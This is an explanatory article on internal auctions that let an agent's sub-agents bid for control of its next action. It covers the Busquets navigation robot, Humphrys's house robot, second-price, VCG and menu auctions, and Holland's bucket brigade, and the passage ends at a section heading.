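# Auctions among sub-agents: how internal bidding selects actions, and how it can be gamed

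## What an internal auction is and what its bids have to reveal

An internal auction is a way for an artificial agent to choose its next action. The agent is made up of smaller decision-makers, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent proposes an action and attaches a numerical bid, and the agent carries out the proposal with the highest bid. The winner controls the next action, or the next few, and in many designs pays for that control in a currency that exists only inside the machine. One ancestor of the idea is *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a mind as many small agents working together.

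### One robot, four ways to decide

*A Multiagent Approach to Qualitative Landmark-Based Navigation* (Busquets, Sierra and López de Màntaras, 2003) describes a wheeled robot that must reach a landmark without a map of the area. One sub-agent, the Pilot, steers around obstacles, and another, the Target Tracker, steers towards the landmark. A Risk Manager turns the camera to look for other landmarks so that the robot does not get lost, and a Rescuer takes over when the robot is stuck. If an obstacle stands between the robot and the landmark, the Target Tracker proposes going straight ahead and the Pilot proposes veering off, but the robot can only do one.

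The designer could give the sub-agents a fixed ranking, with the Pilot on top. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, an influential robot design of the 1980s, arranged behaviours in a similar hierarchy. A fixed ranking works badly when the importance of a goal changes from moment to moment. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys simulated a robot that puts out fires, follows strangers and picks up dirt, and compared a strict ranking (fire, then people, then dirt) with eight sub-agents that competed for each action. The ranking scored 8.612 points per 100 steps and the competition 13.446. The gap probably overstates the advantage of competition, because a genetic algorithm had tuned the sub-agents' reward sizes against the same score, whereas the ranking was a hand-written program. But Humphrys's explanation for the gap is plausible. The competing sub-agents interleaved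 their goals, which a strict ranking does not allow.

The sub-agents could also vote. In DAMN, a navigation system from Carnegie Mellon University, modules voted on a list of possible actions and an arbiter picked one. Voting has a known theoretical limit, which Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas. With three or more actions, no rule can meet all five of these conditions: it works for any set of modules, follows them when they are unanimous, ignores irrelevant alternatives, gives the same answer if one module multiplies all its values by ten, and lets no module win every time. An auction is subject to the same limit and gives up the condition about multiplying by ten, since the size of a bid decides the winner.

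A central planner would learn one policy for everything, which is hard when there are many states. Humphrys's house robot has about 1.2 million possible states, while none of his eight sub-agents handles more than 30. A central planner also has to adapt when goals come and go. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, simulated a robot that feeds wandering cats, with one bidding policy per feeding request, so that a new request only requires adding another copy of the policy. Their best central policy had an average score (requests served minus requests expired) of 51.78, which was higher than the 49.44 for an auction in which only the winner pays but lower than the 72.52 for one in which every bidder pays.

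Busquets and colleagues chose bidding, with bids from 0 to 1 that express urgency. The Pilot does not bid when the path is clear. Near an obstacle it outbids every other agent, but its bid stays below 1 so that a later addition, such as remote human control, could override it. The Target Tracker's bid to move falls as the target's location becomes less certain. Priorities therefore shift with the situation, without anyone having to write down every combination in advance.

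Busquets and colleagues point out that if the Target Tracker always bid more than the Pilot, the robot would get stuck at the first obstacle. No money changes hands in their system, so nothing discourages a high bid. They dealt with this by writing bidding formulas by hand that keep the bids reasonable. They also considered giving each sub-agent limited credit to spend, but the sub-agents would then need a way to earn credit back, and it is hard to decide which of them deserves it.

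### Values, bids and payments

To say what a good bid is, one needs some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and the obstacles around it. An action moves the robot from one state to another and yields a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

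Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a move that earns no reward but lets the next move earn a final reward of 10 has a Q-value of 9. In every state, the best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

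A sub-agent's valuation is what winning is worth to it. Its bid is the number it submits, which may differ from its valuation. Its utility is its valuation minus its payment if it wins, and zero if it loses and pays nothing. A mechanism is the rule that turns the bids into a chosen action and a set of payments.

A strategy is dominant if it serves a bidder best whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no bidder gains by changing only its own, which is a weaker condition. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if a bidder does best by reporting its true valuation. It matters a good deal whether this holds whatever the others do or only when they play their equilibrium strategies.

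*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with an example of two sub-agents, A and B, which value the right to act at 1 and 2. They take part in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction, as the economist William Vickrey showed in 1961.

| A bids | B bids | Winner | Price | A's utility | B's utility |
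| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 101 | B | 100 | 0 | −98 |

The first row is the truthful outcome, and the right sub-agent wins. The second row is also a Nash equilibrium, but the wrong sub-agent wins. A wins and pays nothing, while B could win only by bidding more than 100, and the third row shows what that would cost it. Neither has a reason to change its bid, even though bidding truthfully would never have left either worse off. A's bid of 100 hurts A only if B starts to bid between 1 and 100. A truthful mechanism therefore does not guarantee that bidders who learn by trial and error will end up bidding truthfully.

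Auctions include payments because, without them, bidders can exaggerate their preferences without penalty. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives an example in which three people tell a scheduler how much they value each possible meeting day, and the scheduler picks the day with the highest total. Tuesday has the highest true total, 19, but Alice values Tuesday at 8 and Wednesday at 10. By reporting 2 for Tuesday, she moves the meeting to Wednesday, which gains her 2 but lowers the true total to 16.

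### What specialists and advocates should bid

The right bid for a sub-agent depends on whose reward it serves. A specialist has its own skill but shares in the whole agent's reward. An advocate has its own objective, which may conflict with the others' objectives.

Chang and colleagues built a simulated world of two rooms with three ready-made skills: opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. In the first task, only reaching the green goal gives a reward. Opening the door earns nothing, but it has a high Q-value while the door is shut because the reward lies behind it. If the specialist for each skill bids the Q-value of its own action, the highest bidder is always the one whose action is best for the whole agent. Baum observed this informally in 1996 in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, and Chang and colleagues state it as a proposition.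 The door-opener still needs an income to justify its bid. In many designs, the next winner provides that income by paying for the state it takes over.

An advocate should bid how much more value it expects from winning than from losing, rather than its Q-value. Suppose the cat-feeding robot reaches a junction. Cat A is asleep to the left, so its advocate expects 10 if the robot goes left and 9 if it goes right. Cat B is to the right and about to wander off, so its advocate expects 4 if the robot goes right and 0 if it goes left. If both bid their Q-values, A wins by 10 to 4 and the total value is 10 + 0 = 10. If they bid the differences, A bids 1 and B bids 4, so B wins and the total is 4 + 9 = 13.

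This is not an accident of the numbers. A's difference is larger than B's exactly when

A(left) − A(right) > B(right) − B(left),

which rearranges to A(left) + B(left) > A(right) + B(right). With two advocates whose values are on a common scale, the larger difference always belongs to the proposal with the larger total.

Humphrys used a bid of this kind, and Shabadi and Mallik used one thirty years later. In Humphrys's house robot, an advocate that loses compares the reward it had predicted for its own action with the reward it got under the winner's, and moves its bid towards the difference. Shabadi and Mallik define a "control gain" as the value if the policy wins minus the value if it loses to the worst of the possible winners. Under both methods, an advocate should bid low when another is already serving its goal. In the house robot, the advocate for identifying people learned bids below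 zero for seven of the eight directions in which an unidentified person might appear, because the advocate for following strangers was already making the robot approach everyone to check.

The rearrangement above stops working with more than two advocates. Suppose one cat is alone in a corner with 5 at stake, and four cats are in the opposite corner with 3 at stake each. The highest single bid is 5, so the robot goes to the lone cat, although the other four together stand to lose 12. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this limitation. Even honest bids would not remove it, because the auction compares individual bids and never adds them up.

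### Why parts of one machine would bid strategically

In Busquets and colleagues' robot, each sub-agent's formula returns the same bid whatever the other sub-agents do, so an excessive bid is a programming error rather than dishonesty. Sub-agents start to bid strategically once something adjusts their bids according to what those bids earn.

A programmer can make a sub-agent bid strategically by writing it to compute whichever bid leaves the most money in its balance. This is most likely when different people write the different sub-agents. Poole and Mackworth note that one could in principle write a program that takes an agent's true preferences and submits the false ones that would benefit the agent most.

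Training can produce exaggerated bids without anyone intending it. Chang and colleagues give each specialist a neural network that outputs bids, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the specialist's utility in the auction. Shabadi and Mallik train their policies on the reward for their own objective minus a penalty proportional to the bid. When they set the penalty to zero, all the policies learned to overbid and the robot fed fewer cats. Higher bids won control more often and carried no penalty, so training pushed bids up. Too large a penalty discouraged the policies from bidding at all.

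The third source is survival. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), a system of language-model sub-agents, each sub-agent has a fixed bid and a balance of internal currency, its wealth, and the population changes from one episode to the next. No sub-agent can adjust its bid strategically, but because the rich remain and the poor are removed, the population can come to look as if its members had calculated their bids. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) makes the same point for a general class of such markets. Its sub-agents are programs, not utility-maximisers, and wealth caps what each can bid. A sub-agent that regularly pays more than it earns loses the means to bid, and one that bids too little never gets to act. At equilibrium the market rewards bidding the true value of the state. However, selection favours whatever bidding is profitable, so it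 favours honest bidding only if the payment rule makes honest bids profitable.

### Why not read the values directly?

A designer who can look inside every sub-agent and read the Q-value of its action doesn't need an auction, and can just pick the action with the largest value. Some systems allow this, such as Humphrys's, where the sub-agents keep their Q-values in a form that the system can use directly. A fixed rule turns those values into bids, so no sub-agent can misreport.

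Often, though, there is no such number. A sub-agent in *Economy of Minds* consists of two prompts for a shared language model (one decides whether it is eligible to act, the other what it does), plus its bid and its wealth. Neither prompt contains an estimate of future reward. In the market version of the system of Chang and colleagues, a specialist's valuation depends on what later winners will pay for the state it produces, so it forms only as the specialists trade. The market price of using a sub-agent then becomes the estimate of future reward, as Baum described.

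Even if the modules' values are readable, they may not be comparable. Simpkins and Isbell study a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. A common method adds up the two modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. This works when one team writes both modules with matching rewards. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if someone else had written it. That module would still choose the same actions on its own, but the rabbit as a whole settled at a clearly lower score. They propose a central arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state without using the modules' Q-values, and its performance did not suffer from the change of scale. However, somebody has to write a reward for the rabbit's life as a whole: 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step survived without food,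 and 0 for meeting the wolf.

An auction does not remove this problem for advocates. In Humphrys's robot, if the reward for following walls is 1 and every other reward is 0.001, the wall-follower wins almost everywhere and the robot spends its time standing next to a wall. Making advocates pay for their bids does not help by itself, because an advocate with rewards ten times as large will pay ten times as much. Specialists avoid the problem because they all receive the same reward. Shabadi and Mallik mostly avoid it too, because their objectives are copies of one another. When they added a policy for recharging the battery, they gave its bids a boost that depended on the battery level. The designer of that boost has to judge how much recharging matters relative to feeding cats, because the bids cannot determine this.

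## Truthful auctions for choosing an action, 1961 to 1986

Economists worked out how to make bidders honest long before anyone used bidders inside a machine. They were concerned with people and companies, whose preferences others can't observe directly. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is named after three of these economists, who worked on different problems. William Vickrey studied the sale of a single object (1961), Edward Clarke the financing of public goods (1971) and Theodore Groves the running of a company with many divisions (1973). Vickrey's problem is the simplest, and it resembles an internal auction for a single item, the right to act.

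### Second-price and first-price auctions

Suppose that winning is worth v to a sub-agent, and that the highest bid from anyone else is m. In a second-price auction the sub-agent gets v − m if it wins and 0 if it loses. There are three cases:

- If m is below v, a truthful bid wins and earns v − m, which is positive. Any other bid above m wins at the same price, and any bid below m loses and earns 0.
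- If m is above v, a truthful bid loses and earns 0. A bid high enough to win would earn v − m, which is negative.
- If m equals v, winning and losing both earn 0.

So no bid does better than v, whatever the others bid. Parkes (2008), in *Computational Mechanism Design*, explains that this is because a bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price it faces, only whether it buys at that price. If the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, bidding v would no longer always be best. A bidder with a value of 6, facing rival bids of 7 and 4, would gain by bidding 8, because it would win and pay only 4.

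Stamp dealers were already using the rule in the nineteenth century, as Lucking-Reiley (2000) recounts in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A sub-agent that values winning at 6 and bids 6 therefore earns 0 whether it wins or loses. If the highest rival bid is 4, it could bid 4.01 instead and earn 1.99. The best bid is just above the highest rival bid, so it depends on what the others bid, and no bid can be dominant.

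Bidders in a first-price auction therefore have to guess. In the standard textbook case there are n bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that every rival bids the fraction (n − 1)/n of its value. A bid of b then beats all n − 1 rivals with a probability proportional to b^(n−1), so a bidder with value v wants to maximise (v − b) · b^(n−1). Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, or

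b = v(n − 1)/n

which is the same fraction that the rivals use, so this is an equilibrium. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4 against one rival and 0.64 against four.

The bidder with the highest value still wins here, but only because every bidder bids the same fraction of their value. The sub-agents of one machine are seldom that similar. Vickrey showed that when bidders' values come from different ranges, a bidder who values the object less can win a first-price auction.

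### Groves's payments and Clarke's

Choosing an action differs from selling an object because the chosen action affects every advocate, including those that lost. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers a comparable situation, in which the head of a company makes a decision that affects every division and relies on reports from the division managers. Each manager knows things that the head does not, and may do better for the division by sending false information. Groves proposed crediting each division with its own profit plus the profit the head expects all the other divisions to make, based on the reports, minus a constant. A manager paid this way gains from whatever raises the total profit.

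In the general version, each sub-agent i reports a value bᵢ(a) for every available action a, which may differ from its true value vᵢ(a). The mechanism picks the action c with the highest total reported value. Sub-agent i then pays

pᵢ = hᵢ − Σ bⱼ(c)

where the sum runs over all the other sub-agents j, and hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the others' reports. Each choice of hᵢ gives a different member of what economists call the Groves family.

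The proof of truthfulness is short. Sub-agent i ends up with

vᵢ(c) − pᵢ = vᵢ(c) + Σ bⱼ(c) − hᵢ

Sub-agent i cannot change hᵢ or the others' reports, so its own report matters only through the chosen action c. Its payoff after the payment is highest when c maximises vᵢ(a) + Σ bⱼ(a), while the mechanism chooses c to maximise bᵢ(a) + Σ bⱼ(a). If i reports truthfully, the two expressions are identical and i gets the best result available to it. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy. However, the argument considers sub-agents one at a time, and two that collude can sometimes gain by misreporting.

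Groves compared his payments with ordinary profit sharing, in which each manager gets a salary plus a fixed share of the company's total profit. Specialists are in a similar position because they all draw on the whole agent's reward. Profit sharing is simpler to run, because the head only has to observe the total. But *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* points out that truth-telling is only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing, while it is dominant under Groves's payments. Suppose one specialist overestimates the value of its own action and reports that estimate. A second specialist that shares in the real reward should then inflate its report too, to keep the head from choosing the wrong action. Under Groves's payments it has no reason to do so, because its payment depends on the value the first specialist reported, not on the reward the action would actually earn.

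If hᵢ is zero, the mechanism hands every sub-agent the total reported value of all the others, which takes a lot of money. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, had already found a way to charge people instead. He considered a group that has to decide how much of a public good to buy, where the members usually understate their demand in the hope that others will pay. In the notation above, his rule is

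pᵢ = maxₐ Σ bⱼ(a) − Σ bⱼ(c)

The first term is the most that the others could have had without i, and the second is what they get, so i pays the loss it causes them. Economists call this the pivot payment, because a sub-agent pays only if its report changes the action. With a single object, the rule reduces to Vickrey's. The runner-up would have got the object if the winner had stayed away, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

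Clarke's rule also removes Alice's reason to lie to the meeting scheduler. Her lie moved the meeting from Tuesday, which was worth 8 to her, to Wednesday, which was worth 10. Under the rule she would pay 3 if the meeting fell on Tuesday and 8 if it fell on Wednesday, so she would gain 8 − 3 = 5 by telling the truth and 10 − 8 = 2 by lying.

### Three advocates and a compromise

Three advocates, S1, S2 and S3, value three actions as follows.

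| Action | S1 | S2 | S3 | Total | Total without S1 | Total without S2 | Total without S3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

If the designer sells the right to act, the winner carries out its favourite action. Suppose each advocate bids what its favourite action is worth to it: 10 for S1, 8 for S2 and 5 for S3. S1 wins, pays 8 under the second-price rule and chooses X. X has a total value of 10, the lowest of the three actions. Shabadi and Mallik's "control gain", which compares winning with losing to the worst possible winner, would produce the same bids and action.

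VCG chooses Y, with a total of 18. Without S1, it would have chosen Z, which is worth 12 to the other two. Y is worth 11 to them, so S1 pays the difference of 1. Y would still have won if either S2 or S3 alone were absent, so neither pays anything.

S1 could get X by reporting, say, 20 for it, but it would then pay 12 for an action worth 10 to it and end up with −2, compared with 7 − 1 = 6 if it reported honestly. S2 could get Z by reporting 15 for it, but it would pay 8 and end up with 0, compared with 6 if it reported honestly.

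### When losers care who wins

It isn't clear what an honest bid would be in the sale of control, where the bids were 10, 8 and 5. S1 has no valuation to report until it knows who would win in its place. If S2 would otherwise win and choose Z, winning is worth 10 to S1. If S3 would otherwise win and choose Y, S1 gets 7 anyway, so winning is worth only 3.

Economists use the term "externality" for the effect of a sale on the losing bidders. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, use the example of a patent for sale to competing firms. A firm that fails to get the patent loses more business if some rivals win it than if others do, so what it should pay depends on who else might win. Vickrey's proof does not apply because it assumes a fixed value v.

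One consequence is that the same auction can have several equilibria with different winners. The three advocates have at least these two, under the second-price rule:

| S1 bids | S2 bids | S3 bids | Winner | Price | Action | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | S1 | 8 | X | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | S3 | 3 | Y | 18 |

In the first row, S1 bids to keep S2 from winning. In the second, S1 and S2 each expect S3 to win if they don't, so they bid only what they would gain over Y. Neither has a reason to change its bid. S1 would have to pay 5 to get X, which would leave it with 5, and it already gets 7 from Y. S2 would end up with 8 − 5 = 3, and it already gets 6. Each set of bids is consistent with the expectations behind it, and the rules don't favour the row with the higher total. In a third equilibrium, S2 wins and chooses Z, but this requires S2 to bid at least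 10, which is more than winning could be worth to it.

A bidder may even do better by staying away. In the first row, S2 gets nothing. If S2 withdrew and the others knew it, S1 would face only S3. S1 would bid 3, S3 would win with 5, and S2 would get 6 from Y without paying. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) proves that both likely losers and likely winners can gain by staying away. It opens with a real case in which the French food company BSN proposed that its powerful rival Nestlé take over the mineral-water maker Perrier. BSN's boss reportedly feared the other suitor, Italy's Agnelli group, even more. The effect depends on bidders knowing who is taking part, so a designer could prevent it by keeping the list of bidders secret.

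Externalities also mean that the losers may be willing to pay. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, constructed the auction that earns a seller the most when buyers harm one another. The seller collects money from buyers who do not get the object, and if the harm is large enough, it earns the most by keeping the object and charging buyers for doing so. The designer of an internal auction wants a good action rather than revenue, but externalities matter there too, because if agents bid only what they would pay to win, the auction ignores most of what the losers care about.

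VCG avoids the problem by having S1 report what each action is worth to it, since those three values do not depend on who else is bidding. Jehiel and Moldovanu confirm that VCG still picks the outcome with the highest total value when losers care who wins, as long as each bidder knows its own values. But each advocate has to value every action, so with 100 actions it must report 100 numbers.

### What the mechanism takes for granted

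VCG adds up values, so it needs a common scale as much as a simpler auction does. If someone wrote S2's rewards ten times as large, Z would win with a total of 84 against 72 for Y, and S2 would pay only 8.

The proof also assumes that a sub-agent's utility is its value minus its payment. Parkes notes that this rules out budget limits. A sub-agent with too little wealth to back its true valuation cannot meaningfully report it. The payments must also matter to the sub-agent. If the machine deducts them from a balance that affects neither the sub-agent's training nor its survival, the sub-agent loses nothing by exaggerating. Groves saw that the currency need not be money and suggested treating the compensation as "success indicators". A penalty in a training reward can serve the same purpose.

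The third assumption is private values, meaning that each sub-agent can work out its own values without knowing what the others know. This may be hard to meet inside a robot. Suppose only the obstacle-avoidance sub-agent detects a wall, and another sub-agent is trying to drive straight to a target behind it. The second sub-agent will truthfully report a high value for driving straight ahead, even though the wall makes that action useless.

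Jehiel and Moldovanu study bidders who hold information that affects one another's values. They show that if this information has several independent dimensions, no mechanism makes the best choice every time, even in equilibrium, except in special cases. Unlike an auctioneer of telephone licences, a designer of sub-agents can remedy this by giving all of them the same sensor readings. The sub-agents may still have different objectives, but none of them holds back facts that another needs.

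Finally, the proof concerns a single choice. If today's action changes which auctions happen tomorrow, the values depend on how those auctions turn out.

### Doing without payments

The limit on voting that Simpkins and Isbell cite concerns how to combine preferences that are already known. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on getting participants to report their preferences honestly. If there are at least three possible outcomes, each of which can win under some set of reports, and participants may have any preferences at all, then the only rules without payments that make honesty a dominant strategy are dictatorships, in which one fixed participant always gets its way. Gibbard's proof appeared in the same 1973 issue of *Econometrica* as Groves's article.

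Shoham and Grenager (2002), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate the problem with four children choosing a sport. Two vote for volleyball and one for soccer. The fourth, Ray, likes basketball best and volleyball least. An honest vote for basketball would guarantee volleyball, so he votes for soccer and gets an even chance of avoiding volleyball.

The theorem has a large loophole, because real preferences often have some structure. Parkes mentions the case where the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose three sub-agents want a robot to drive at speeds of 2, 5 and 9, and the robot follows the middle request. The sub-agent that wants 9 gains nothing by asking for 20, since the middle request is still 5.

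The three advocates in the table happen to have preferences of this kind, with Y between X and Z. Their favourites are X, Y and Z, so the middle-request rule chooses Y, the best action, without payments. But the rule ignores how strong each preference is. A truthful mechanism needs payments to take that into account. If X were worth 30 to S1, its total would be 30 against 18 for Y, and the middle-request rule would still choose Y. VCG would switch to X and charge S1 12.

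### Does it matter where the money goes?

S1 paid 1 in the example, and nobody received it. Splitting that payment between S2 and S3 would give them a reason to lie. If S2 reported 13.9 for Z, Y would still win, by 18 to 17.9, but S1's charge would rise from 1 to 6.9, and S2 would collect half of it.

No cleverer scheme removes the difficulty altogether. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that a mechanism cannot make truth-telling dominant, always choose the action with the highest total value, and have payments that always sum to zero. Parkes credits a result of this kind to Leonid Hurwicz. The case of two bidders and one object shows why. Green and Laffont had found that only payments from the Groves family can combine the first two properties. With values v₁ and v₂, those payments add up to

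h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁) − max(v₁, v₂)

For a balanced budget, h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁) must therefore always equal the larger of the two values. Suppose that each value can be 0 or 1. The sum must be 0 if both values are 0 and 1 if both are 1, and adding these two cases gives h₁(0) + h₂(0) + h₁(1) + h₂(1) = 1. Adding the two mixed cases, where one value is 0 and the other is 1, gives the same four terms, but their total must now be 2 because the larger value is 1 in each case, which is a contradiction.

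The expected externality mechanism balances the budget and picks the best action. It bases payments on each report's average effect on the others, calculated from known probabilities for their values. Truth-telling is then only an equilibrium, and it depends on everyone having the right probabilities. Another approach returns part of the surplus in ways that no recipient can influence. Clarke thought the surplus would hardly matter in a large group. Under some simplifying assumptions, he estimated it at no more than 0.05% of the cost of the public good for more than ten participants, but few machines have that many sub-agents competing over one choice.

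Among people, the surplus is a real loss. Parkes gives the example of friends who auction the use of a shared car for the evening and would rather not throw away the proceeds. Inside a machine, the currency can buy only control, and the designer can create or delete it at will. The agent as a whole benefits from the action, not from the payments, so an unbalanced budget is harmless if each payment is only a term in a sub-agent's training reward. Groves similarly held that his success indicators did not have to add up to any particular share of the profits.

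It stops being harmless when balances carry over and limit later bids. Suppose S1 starts with 20 units and pays 1 per choice, the same choice keeps coming up, and rewards are not added to its balance. After twenty choices S1 has nothing left to bid, although it never got its favourite action. The mechanism then compares 11 for Y with 12 for Z and picks Z, so the true total drops from 18 to 12. Paying rewards in the same currency would fix this particular case, since S1 would receive 7 and pay 1 each time.

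Truth-telling is no longer a dominant strategy if the poorest sub-agent faces deletion, because VCG assumes that bidders do not care what their rivals pay. S2's false report of 13.9 for Z costs S2 nothing, even if S2 gets no share of the proceeds. S2 has no reason to make this report in a single auction, but when survival depends on wealth, it gains from anything that reduces S1's wealth.

The budget can also run a deficit. In many internal auctions an action is available only because some sub-agent proposed it. If S3 proposed Y, removing S3 also removes Y, and the best remaining action for S1 and S2 is X, worth 10 to them. With S3 they get Y, worth 13. Clarke's formula gives S3 a payment of 10 − 13 = −3, so S3 receives 3 for proposing Y. S1 still pays 1, and the machine has to create the other 2 units. This version rewards useful proposals, but a designer who wanted a fixed supply of currency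 could not use it.

### Offering a price for each action

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, studied an auction that also covers every action but has a simpler payment rule. Each bidder offers a payment for each possible decision. An auctioneer with no preferences of its own chooses the decision with the highest total offers. Every bidder then pays what it offered for that decision, so the mechanism never has to calculate what would have happened without a particular bidder. They had in mind such things as construction contracts and attempts to influence politicians.

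The drawback of this simplicity is that no bidder has a dominant strategy, since everyone pays their own offer and would like to pay less. The analysis also assumes that the bidders know one another's values. Bernheim and Whinston call a menu of offers truthful if the bidder subtracts the same amount from its value for every decision, and offers zero where the result would be negative. The menu therefore doesn't report the bidder's full values, but it correctly shows how much more one decision is worth to the bidder than another. The bidder keeps the subtracted amount as a fixed profit.

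For the three advocates, these menus form an equilibrium:

| Advocate | Offer for X | Offer for Y | Offer for Z | Profit if Y wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| S3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | |

The totals are equal, and in equilibrium the tie goes to the action with the highest true value, which is Y. If S1 withdrew its offer of 1, Z would win and S1 would get nothing. To get X, S1 would have to pay 4, which would leave it with the same 6.

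Bernheim and Whinston proved that this holds in general. Whatever the others offer, at least one of a bidder's best responses is a truthful menu. An equilibrium in truthful menus always exists, and every such equilibrium leads to the decision with the highest total value. With only two bidders, the profits are the same as under VCG.

With three sub-agents, the payments in the two auctions can differ. S3 pays 3 in the menu auction but nothing under VCG. S2 and S3 both prefer Y to X, and Y would still win if only one of them withdrew, so VCG charges neither. If both withdrew, X would win. In the menu auction, they must together pay 3 to match S1's offer for X, but the equilibrium doesn't determine how they split it. S2 could instead pay 2 and S3 pay 1.

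The menu auction also has bad equilibria. In Bernheim and Whinston's example, two bidders could divide an object into two parts for a total value of 12. But if each bids 7 for the whole and nothing for the parts, one of them gets everything, for a total value of 8. Neither has a reason to bid for a part if the other does not.

The same thing can happen to the compromise in the table. Suppose S1 offers 10 for X, S2 offers 7 for Z, S3 offers 3 for Z, and no one bids on Y. X and Z tie at 10, Z wins, and the total value is 12. Y is worth at most 7 to any one advocate, so none can profitably bid more than 10 for it alone.

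Bernheim and Whinston argue that bidders who can talk to each other would not stay in such a position, since they would all gain by agreeing to move. They prove that the equilibria that survive this kind of joint deviation give the bidders exactly the same profits as the truthful equilibria. Sub-agents that each adjust their own offers by trial and error may stay there, because none of them gains by making an offer for Y unless at least one other does so at the same time.

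## Rules that pay one another, 1985 to 2001

The mechanisms of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves settle a single choice. In many tasks the reward arrives only after a long series of actions, and it is hard to tell which actions deserve credit. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) proposed letting the sub-agents assign credit by paying one another. Each sub-agent that wins the right to act pays those that acted just before it, so credit passes backwards from the reward like buckets along a line of people. His sub-agents are simple if-then rules, each a specialist, and they share the whole agent's reward.

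### How a classifier system works

Holland called his rules classifiers and the whole design a classifier system. A rule has a condition and a message that it sends when it acts. Suppose a robot's sensors produce three digits, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, that show whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the target is visible and whether the battery is low. The condition 1## matches every reading that starts with 1, because # stands for "don't care". The condition 11# is more specific, since it also requires a visible target. A rule's message can move the robot or trigger other rules at the next step.

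Each rule also has a strength, a number that serves both as a record of its usefulness and as its money. One cycle has five steps:

1. The system compares every current message with every rule's condition.
2. Each matching rule makes a bid.
3. The highest bidders send their messages and lose the amount they bid.
4. The rules whose messages triggered a winner share its payment equally.
5. If the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

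The bid is

b = c · r · s

where s is the rule's strength, r is its specificity (the number of digits it specifies) and c is a constant such as 1/8. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who survives if customers pay at least as much as the supplies cost. Nothing has to remember the whole sequence of actions, because each payment involves only two neighbouring steps. When rules go bankrupt, the system replaces them with new ones, which a genetic algorithm makes by recombining and altering strong rules.

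### Three rules and a reward of 50

Suppose three rules always act in the same order, and the last one's action earns a reward of 50. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of that. The first rule's payment leaves the system, because no rule acted before it.

| After episode | First rule | Middle rule | Last rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
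| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 4 | 101.48 | 120.92 | 237.56 |

In episode 1, every rule pays 10. Each of the first two gets 10 back from the next rule, and the last gets 50, which brings its total to 140. In episode 2, the last rule therefore bids 14, and the middle rule gains 4. In episode 3, the middle rule bids 10.4, and the first rule gains 0.4.

If the episodes continue, all three strengths approach 500, where each rule bids 50 and receives 50. The last rule reaches the halfway point, 300, after 7 episodes, the middle rule after 17 and the first after 27. Each additional rule adds about ten episodes, so the first rule in a chain of ten would need about 97.

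Holland acknowledged that credit takes around n repetitions to travel back n steps, and in the example the first payment to arrive is only 0.4. His remedy was a rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as a "going home" rule that applies from the moment a person sets off until they arrive, whatever route they take. The reward on arrival strengthens this rule directly, and the next time the plan begins, this rule pays the rule that started the plan. But something first has to discover a suitable rule. The patent *Method of controlling a classifier system* describes one method, which monitors the payments between rules and creates new rules that carry credit back faster.

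### Why the rule economies broke down

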